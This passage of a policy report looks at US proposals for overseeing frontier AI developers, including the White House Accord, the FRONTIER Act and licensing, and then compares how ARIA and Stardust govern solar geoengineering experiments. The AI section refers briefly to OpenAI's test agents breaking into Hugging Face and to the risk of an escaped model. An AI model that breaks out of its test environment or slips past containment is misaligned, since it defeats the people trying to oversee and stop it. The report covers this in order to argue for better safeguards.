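CAISI is also small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Alphabet spent that much on research and development about every 86 minutes in 2025. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because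 nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and then withdrew the removal of the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

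Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team to check that those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
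4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls apply during training as well as after release, whereas the companies' own safety frameworks have tended to concentrate on releases.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance by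 the same day.

These requirements are modest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed agreements with outside evaluators by mid-November, so the accord will probably have more effect on the other signatories, if they choose auditors skilled enough to find problems and give those auditors enough access.

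The companies face no penalty under the accord if they miss a deadline. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the administration would have to want to bring the case.

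Voluntary agreements can still be useful. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Lawmakers would then have working examples to copy, but the companies would have written them, probably based on what they could comfortably meet.

### Two bills that would go further

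Two weeks before the accord, ten representatives from both parties told House leaders that voluntary industry reporting was not enough. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) reports that they cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which OpenAI did not notice for a week.

The most ambitious proposal before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill counts later fine-tuning towards that total, so a company could not avoid the law by building a new model on an old one (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

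The duties increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell a Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it, and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The very largest would also have to undergo continuing assessment by an *independent verification organisation*, a private body with a federal licence. According to PolicyRisk, the revenue thresholds for large and very large developers are $50 million and $5 billion respectively.

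The licensed verifiers are the most original part of the bill. California's SB 53 holds a company only to the framework it wrote. According to FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, the verifiers would instead judge whether a company's framework, if properly followed, would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Much would depend on who the verifiers were, because the companies would hire them and few organisations can do the work. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest and would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

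Companies that broke the law would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. A violation that lasted 100 days could cost $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophe, as reported by PolicyRisk, has the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. An escape like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count, which may be why one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

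Supporters say the bill would spare companies a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the question of whether a federal standard should override state laws has stalled federal AI policy for years. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 could leave the public with less protection than Californians have now.

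A narrower Senate proposal from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would use the Pentagon's buying power. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose who can access their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own in worrying ways. The companies would have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

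| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act | Senate bill on Pentagon contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more |
| Outside checks | Auditor that the company chooses | Annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest | Disclosure to the Pentagon |
| Incident reports | No deadline among the agreed dates | To the Commerce Department, and to states that opt in | Within 72 hours for national security incidents, seven days for serious flaws or worrying behaviour |
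| Who could enforce it | Nobody directly | US attorney general and participating states | The Pentagon |
| Latest status | In effect, with deadlines from 31 December | In committee in early September | Proposed by early October |

The Senate bill would work like a funding condition and have the same gap, since it would not cover a company that refused military work or lost it, as Anthropic has. The reports would also go to a department that wants to deploy these models quickly. Gillibrand is concerned that the department is doing so "without commonsense guardrails", but the bill would mainly give its officials more information and rely on them to act on it.

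Neither bill seems close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Both proposals will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, perhaps as part of a larger bill.

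### Moving frontier research into a public laboratory

Some people would end the reliance on private laboratories. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people, mainly to beat China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an international laboratory for the sake of safety. It would be the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would stop such work everywhere else.

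A public laboratory would have no shareholders expecting a return, so it could take a year to make a model safe. Inspectors would have one site to monitor instead of a dozen. If the laboratory had a true monopoly, it would also have no competitors to race against.

The strongest objection to a government-run laboratory is that it would give very few people an extraordinary amount of power. The government would also fund, perform and regulate the research, removing a useful separation between those roles. Officials would almost certainly classify most of the laboratory's work, and Project AGILE shows how little even an agency's own directors may know about secret work. An international board would reduce any one government's control, but its members might disagree about whether to stop a dangerous experiment.

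In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI could also provoke rivals to sabotage it. An international laboratory avoids this only if the main rivals join. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the system was running.

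Cost is a smaller but real objection. CERN, the European physics laboratory that advocates often cite as a model, has a budget of well under $2 billion a year, a small fraction of what Alphabet alone spends on research and development. Governments would have to spend on Alphabet's scale or take over what the companies have built.

Without an agreement that includes China, a public laboratory would mostly change who competes to develop AI. A more modest plan, to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, has better prospects. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for it in June. The pilot programme gives academic researchers computing power and data. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reports. With more computing power, university scientists could check some of the companies' claims, though not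 those about models that the companies keep private.

### Licensing private laboratories

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to train or release a model above some level of capability, and could lose it for unsafe conduct. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. Governments already require similar permission for nuclear reactors and new medicines. Licensing would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that their work was safe before going ahead.

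The most serious difficulty with licensing AI models is that nobody knows how to show that a model is safe. A drug regulator can ask for trials with agreed standards, but researchers still disagree about how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. An AI regulator would therefore have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them. Critics also fear that licensing would protect the largest companies, which can afford the paperwork and would help to write the rules. A national licence would also not bind laboratories in other countries, and Americans might download their models.

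The government can avoid part of the first difficulty by licensing the laboratory's precautions and leaving the safety of each model for later. Britain does something like this for genetically modified microbes. Its workplace regulator asks how dangerous a new organism could plausibly be and whether the containment is good enough, without having to predict everything the organism might do. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, who can copy the model's weights, and how soon staff would notice an escape. Engineers can answer these questions today, and OpenAI's answers before the Hugging Face break-in would have been poor.

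Such a licence would not solve the problem of foreign competitors, and it could delay each major model from American companies by some weeks. That delay seems reasonable for research that has already led to break-ins at other organisations. The current administration disagrees, and even the FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers, not the developers. Under that bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only once catastrophe was imminent, and by then an escaped model might be running on computers that no American official could switch off.

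## Solar geoengineering as a direct comparison

ARIA, the British research agency, and the company Stardust Solutions are both studying ways to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They have similar budgets, £56.8 million and $75 million respectively, but very different rules.

Stardust is a start-up with no parent company to overrule it, no other product whose customers it might lose and no public shareholders, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a large technology company like Alphabet would handle the same research. The two programmes also overlap less than one might expect from their budgets, because ARIA spreads its money over 22 projects and several methods, while Stardust concentrates on one method.

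### What the particles would do

Stardust's method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, above almost all weather, where they would reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines briefly cooled the Earth. A paper by Stardust's own scientists, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector et al., 2026), says that reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would be enough to bring the average temperature back to its pre-industrial level.

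Winds would carry the particles around the world, so no country could cool only itself or keep any change in rainfall within its own borders. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, and they would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so someone would have to keep spraying. If the spraying stopped after several decades, the warming that the particles had masked could return quickly, a danger known as termination shock.

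A small outdoor experiment would do none of this. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that it also could not reveal the effects on climate, because only global use would show them. Even then, natural weather variation could mask the effect on a region for years or decades. The main risk of today's experiments is therefore what their results might let someone do later, and a reviewer who asks only whether the experiment is safe will miss that risk.

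### ARIA's rules for outdoor experiments

ARIA announced its Exploring Climate Cooling programme's projects in spring 2025. Most of them use computer models, laboratories or observations of nature, and some study ethics and governance. Five include outdoor experiments, which ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes:

| Experiment | Place | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it | Northern Canada | First season completed |
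| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Great Barrier Reef, Australia | Building on tests that predate ARIA's funding |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds | Britain | No outdoor work before 2028 |
| Adding electric charge to a patch of fog the size of a tennis court | Britain | Three possible sites, with tests in winter 2027–28 if approved |
| Exposing milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere | Undecided | Design and search for a site |

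Only the last experiment concerns Stardust's method. A glider would carry the dust up in a container and bring it back for analysis, without releasing any.

The effects of every experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and researchers may not release toxic material. Before ARIA approves an experiment, the team must consult local people and involve them in its design. Independent specialists assess its legality and environmental impact, and ARIA publishes their assessments before the work starts.

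The plan then goes to an oversight committee of outside experts. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025), the committee can refuse a plan on first review, and the team must then revise it. If the committee is still dissatisfied, it can only advise against funding. ARIA's chief executive, who answers to Parliament, makes the final decision. ARIA must publish the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply before any experiment begins. Committee members receive £575 a day whatever they recommend, and they may criticise the decision in public.

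This is a stronger check than the ethics advice at DARPA, because overruling the committee would be publicly embarrassing. But the committee has no veto, and ARIA chose the first members.

All the teams have also signed a binding pledge to publish their experimental data and let anyone use their patents free of charge for research. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, but it has answered questions about this programme under the separate rules on environmental information.

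### The first approval

The Arctic experiment was the first to go through this process. The committee sent its advice on 9 December 2025, and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding nine days later. His letter, ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), set several conditions. ARIA's staff had to commission an independent check that the project complied with the law, including Indigenous rights. The team had to explain to local people how they could withdraw their consent and how it would handle dissent.

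Gur was satisfied that the two communities where the work would take place, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq, had given informed consent. He was less sure about the organisations that represent Inuit people nationally and internationally, and told staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult them before the experiments started. The experiments began in January, within about six weeks of his letter.

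The letter lets outsiders read exactly what worried the reviewers, which is valuable and rare in all the fields covered so far. It also shows the limits of ARIA's approach, because Gur released the money before the legal check and some of the consultation had taken place.

### Stardust's money and its customers

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in 2023, and two of them had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. The company is registered in Delaware, has its headquarters near Tel Aviv and says it has no ties to the Israeli government. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company raised $60 million of its funding in an October 2025 round led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, also took part.

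Stardust wants to sell governments the particles, the equipment to spray them and the means to monitor them, and it has hired a Washington lobbying firm. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company told potential investors in a 2023 presentation that full-scale use could begin by 2035 and bring in about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

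Stardust's later work implies a much bigger market. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026) summarises one of the company's papers, which estimates that reflecting 1% of sunlight would require factories able to make 10 million tonnes of particles a year, at about $5 a kilogram. That comes to $50 billion a year, excluding the cost of aircraft. The investors will receive little of this money unless governments decide to use the technology.

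### What Stardust has published

For its first three years, Stardust kept its particles secret, and scientists who wanted to study them had to sign nondisclosure agreements. On 14 May 2026, it posted papers revealing what the particles are made of. The first type is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, about half a micrometre across. The second, still in development, adds a core of calcium carbonate to reflect more light.

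Stardust argues that these particles would damage the ozone layer less than some other minerals would, because they barely react with the gases involved. It also treated the powder to repel water, which reduced clumping. With the treatment, 50% to 85% of the powder by mass came out of the sprayer as separate, sufficiently small particles, compared with 10% without it.

SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collects outside scientists' mixed reactions to the work. David Keith of the University of Chicago liked the research on coatings, but thought the spraying method was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. He also thought the unknown risks were greater for a new particle than for sulphates, which volcanoes have put into the stratosphere many times. Ali Akherati, who works for a nonprofit that studies solar geoengineering, pointed out that sulphuric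 acid already in the stratosphere would coat the particles, which might then behave much like the sulphates they are meant to improve on.

None of these objections is fatal, and Stardust has submitted the papers to journals. But outsiders could raise them only after the company had spent three years on its design. ARIA's teams must publish their data even if the results are disappointing, whereas Stardust can choose what to release.

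It is unclear how far patents will restrict other researchers. Hiar describes patents as a key part of the company's business strategy. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon told SRM360 that patents seemed secondary, given how much technical detail the company had published. Ramos and Santos could not yet find the company's patent application, since patent offices normally don't publish applications until 18 months after filing.

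### Stardust's safeguards

Stardust's guiding principles are a "voluntary code of conduct", as quoted in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026). The company's technical proposal is more specific. For example, the particles would have to meet existing standards for toxicity and air pollution, and operators would have to be able to measure and adjust the amount of reflected sunlight within about a month. Waxman and colleagues write that governments are responsible for setting and enforcing such requirements.

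The most important safeguard is the company's promise not to act alone, but reports of it differ. Meyer (2025) wrote in October that the company would wait until "global governments" authorised the use of its technology. The following April, Hiar reported that its leaders would allow it if "a national government" judged it safe and necessary. Both are journalists' summaries, so the company may not have changed its position. The difference still matters because the technology affects every country, and under the second version one government's approval would be enough.

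In 2024 Stardust hired Janos Pasztor, a former head of a climate governance initiative, to review its plans. According to SRM360, he insisted that his report be public and that his fee go to an organisation of his choice. By April 2026 he was dissatisfied. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, he asked how the company was putting its principles into practice, and said that without specific action its endorsement of his report was "meaningless". A paid adviser who can publish is useful, but Pasztor could not make the company follow his advice.

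### Has Stardust tested anything outdoors?

There is no public evidence that Stardust has released its own particles into the atmosphere, but it has done some outdoor work. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the 2023 presentation to investors described unannounced low-altitude experiments with "test particles". Stardust replied that these were equipment checks with commercially available materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows, and did not count as geoengineering experiments. SRM360 still lists them as an experiment because they seem to have been intended to advance the technology.

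The company told Undark (2025) that it would test its particles only in a "contained, non-dispersive manner" and publish information about the tests. One plan was to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet flying at 18 kilometres and expose the particles to it on board. Scientists expected this work to begin in April 2026, but SRM360 cites later reports that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

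The argument over smoke is partly about who decides what counts as an experiment. ARIA's committee would have had a chance to question such a test in advance, while Stardust decided for itself whether its test was an experiment.

### What the law requires

Few countries have laws written for geoengineering research. In 2010 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to avoid geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was enough science to justify it, with an exception for small-scale studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. A 1977 treaty bans changing the environment as a weapon but does not restrict peaceful research.

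In the United States, anyone planning to release particles to alter how much sunlight the atmosphere lets through must notify the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration at least ten days ahead. The rule does not require permission, and the maximum fine is $10,000. It would probably not cover a sealed test inside an aircraft. Some states have banned the practice, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. These bans apply regardless of who funds the work, unlike a funding condition.

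A small company called Make Sunsets shows how weak the federal rules are. It launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. In 2023 Mexico announced a ban after a start-up's release there, according to Futurism's *Who Sun It*. The US Environmental Protection Agency has demanded information about the company, but it was still launching balloons in February 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

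University scientists have fared worse. Harvard gave up an experiment called SCoPEx in 2024 after years of controversy. The same year, the city of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington test that sprayed sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. According to the EPA, the mayor first heard of the test from the media. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* observes that experiments in public view have met strong resistance while similar work has advanced in less visible settings. Scientists may conclude that secrecy is safer, although the lack of warning partly caused the trouble in Alameda.

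### The two compared

ARIA's column in the table is based on its published rules and patent pledge. Stardust has no comparable rules for approving experiments, so its column is based on the company's own statements, SRM360's record of its tests, and US reporting law.

| | ARIA-funded experiment | Stardust experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | ARIA's chief executive, after advice from the oversight committee | The company, plus any authority whose permission local law requires |
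| What it must disclose beforehand | Environmental and legal assessments, the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply | In the United States, a notice ten days before a release. Elsewhere, whatever local law requires |
| Who can stop it | ARIA, the committee (once), or a regulator. ARIA also pauses if local support is too weak | The company, or a government with a law that applies |
| Who owns the results | Teams can hold patents, but research use is free and data are public | The company, which is seeking patents |
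| Who pays for harm | No compensation scheme in ARIA's rules, so ordinary liability law | No announced scheme, so ordinary liability law, up to what the company can pay |

ARIA has the stricter rules in every row but the last. Its experiments are so small that compensation may never matter, but it would matter if the technology were used on a large scale. A farmer who lost a crop to drought would have to prove that the particles had caused the drought, which would be extremely hard because of the natural variation that Waxman and colleagues describe.

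Stardust has proposed a partial answer in *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector, Kushnir and Waxman, 2026), which suggests building an identifying signature into each particle so that any country could tell where it came from. Measurements of these signatures would go into a public database. This could expose a government that sprayed in secret, but it would not show whether the spraying had caused a particular drought. The proposal would also favour manufactured particles, including Stardust's own product, over sulphates.

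### Does research make use more likely?

Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. One fear is that the promise of a cheap fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The climate scientists Michael Mann and Raymond Pierrehumbert called ARIA's programme a "dangerous distraction" and compared it to "taking aspirin for cancer". Another fear is that each successful experiment makes the next, larger one easier to justify. The encyclopaedia article *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme* says that some of the programme's researchers hoped to scale up promising methods within ten years.

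ARIA replies that it funds neither deployment nor research to facilitate it. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, its programme director, Symes (2026), argues that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming, and that without good evidence someone might use these methods with no proper public debate. His argument is strongest for research on side effects, which could give governments reasons to refuse deployment. Research does sometimes produce such reasons. The Arctic Ice Project, which studied spreading tiny glass beads over sea ice, closed amid environmental and practical concerns.

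But ARIA cannot control what others do with its findings. Although its patent pledge keeps commercial developers from using the teams' inventions freely, anyone, including Stardust, can read the data. If the glider experiment showed that a mineral stayed stable in the stratosphere, that would help a company choose its next particle.

Some experts also work with both public and private programmes. Piers Forster, who co-chairs ARIA's oversight committee, is leading a modelling study with Stardust that began in early 2026, according to the University of Leeds' *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*. He says the team will publish both negative and positive results. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the field has few specialists, and Stardust's critics have asked for independent modelling. But the study still gives the co-chair of a public oversight committee a working relationship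 with the best-funded private developer.

Critics of Stardust mostly worry about its motives. Keith told the broadcaster DW that competition works well for products that are easy to test, but that he was much more sceptical of private money "where the whole issue is trust". Shuchi Talati, another member of ARIA's committee, told Hiar that the company could not set its own safety standards and then certify that it met them. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, answers that governments may need the technology in ten years, and that it would be far worse if nobody had finished the engineering and safety work by then.

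Yedvab concedes part of the objection in his reply, since a finished product is easier to use than an idea. The concern applies more strongly to his company than to ARIA, whose researchers are paid whether or not anyone sprays particles.

Better evidence may not settle who decides. *Who decides?* (ARIA, 2026) describes three ARIA-funded crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric particles. They failed to agree on a system of governance in any of the three. Players representing states exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their domestic experiments, and often ignored the scientists in the room. The 2010 UN decision depends on the same line because it exempts small-scale studies.
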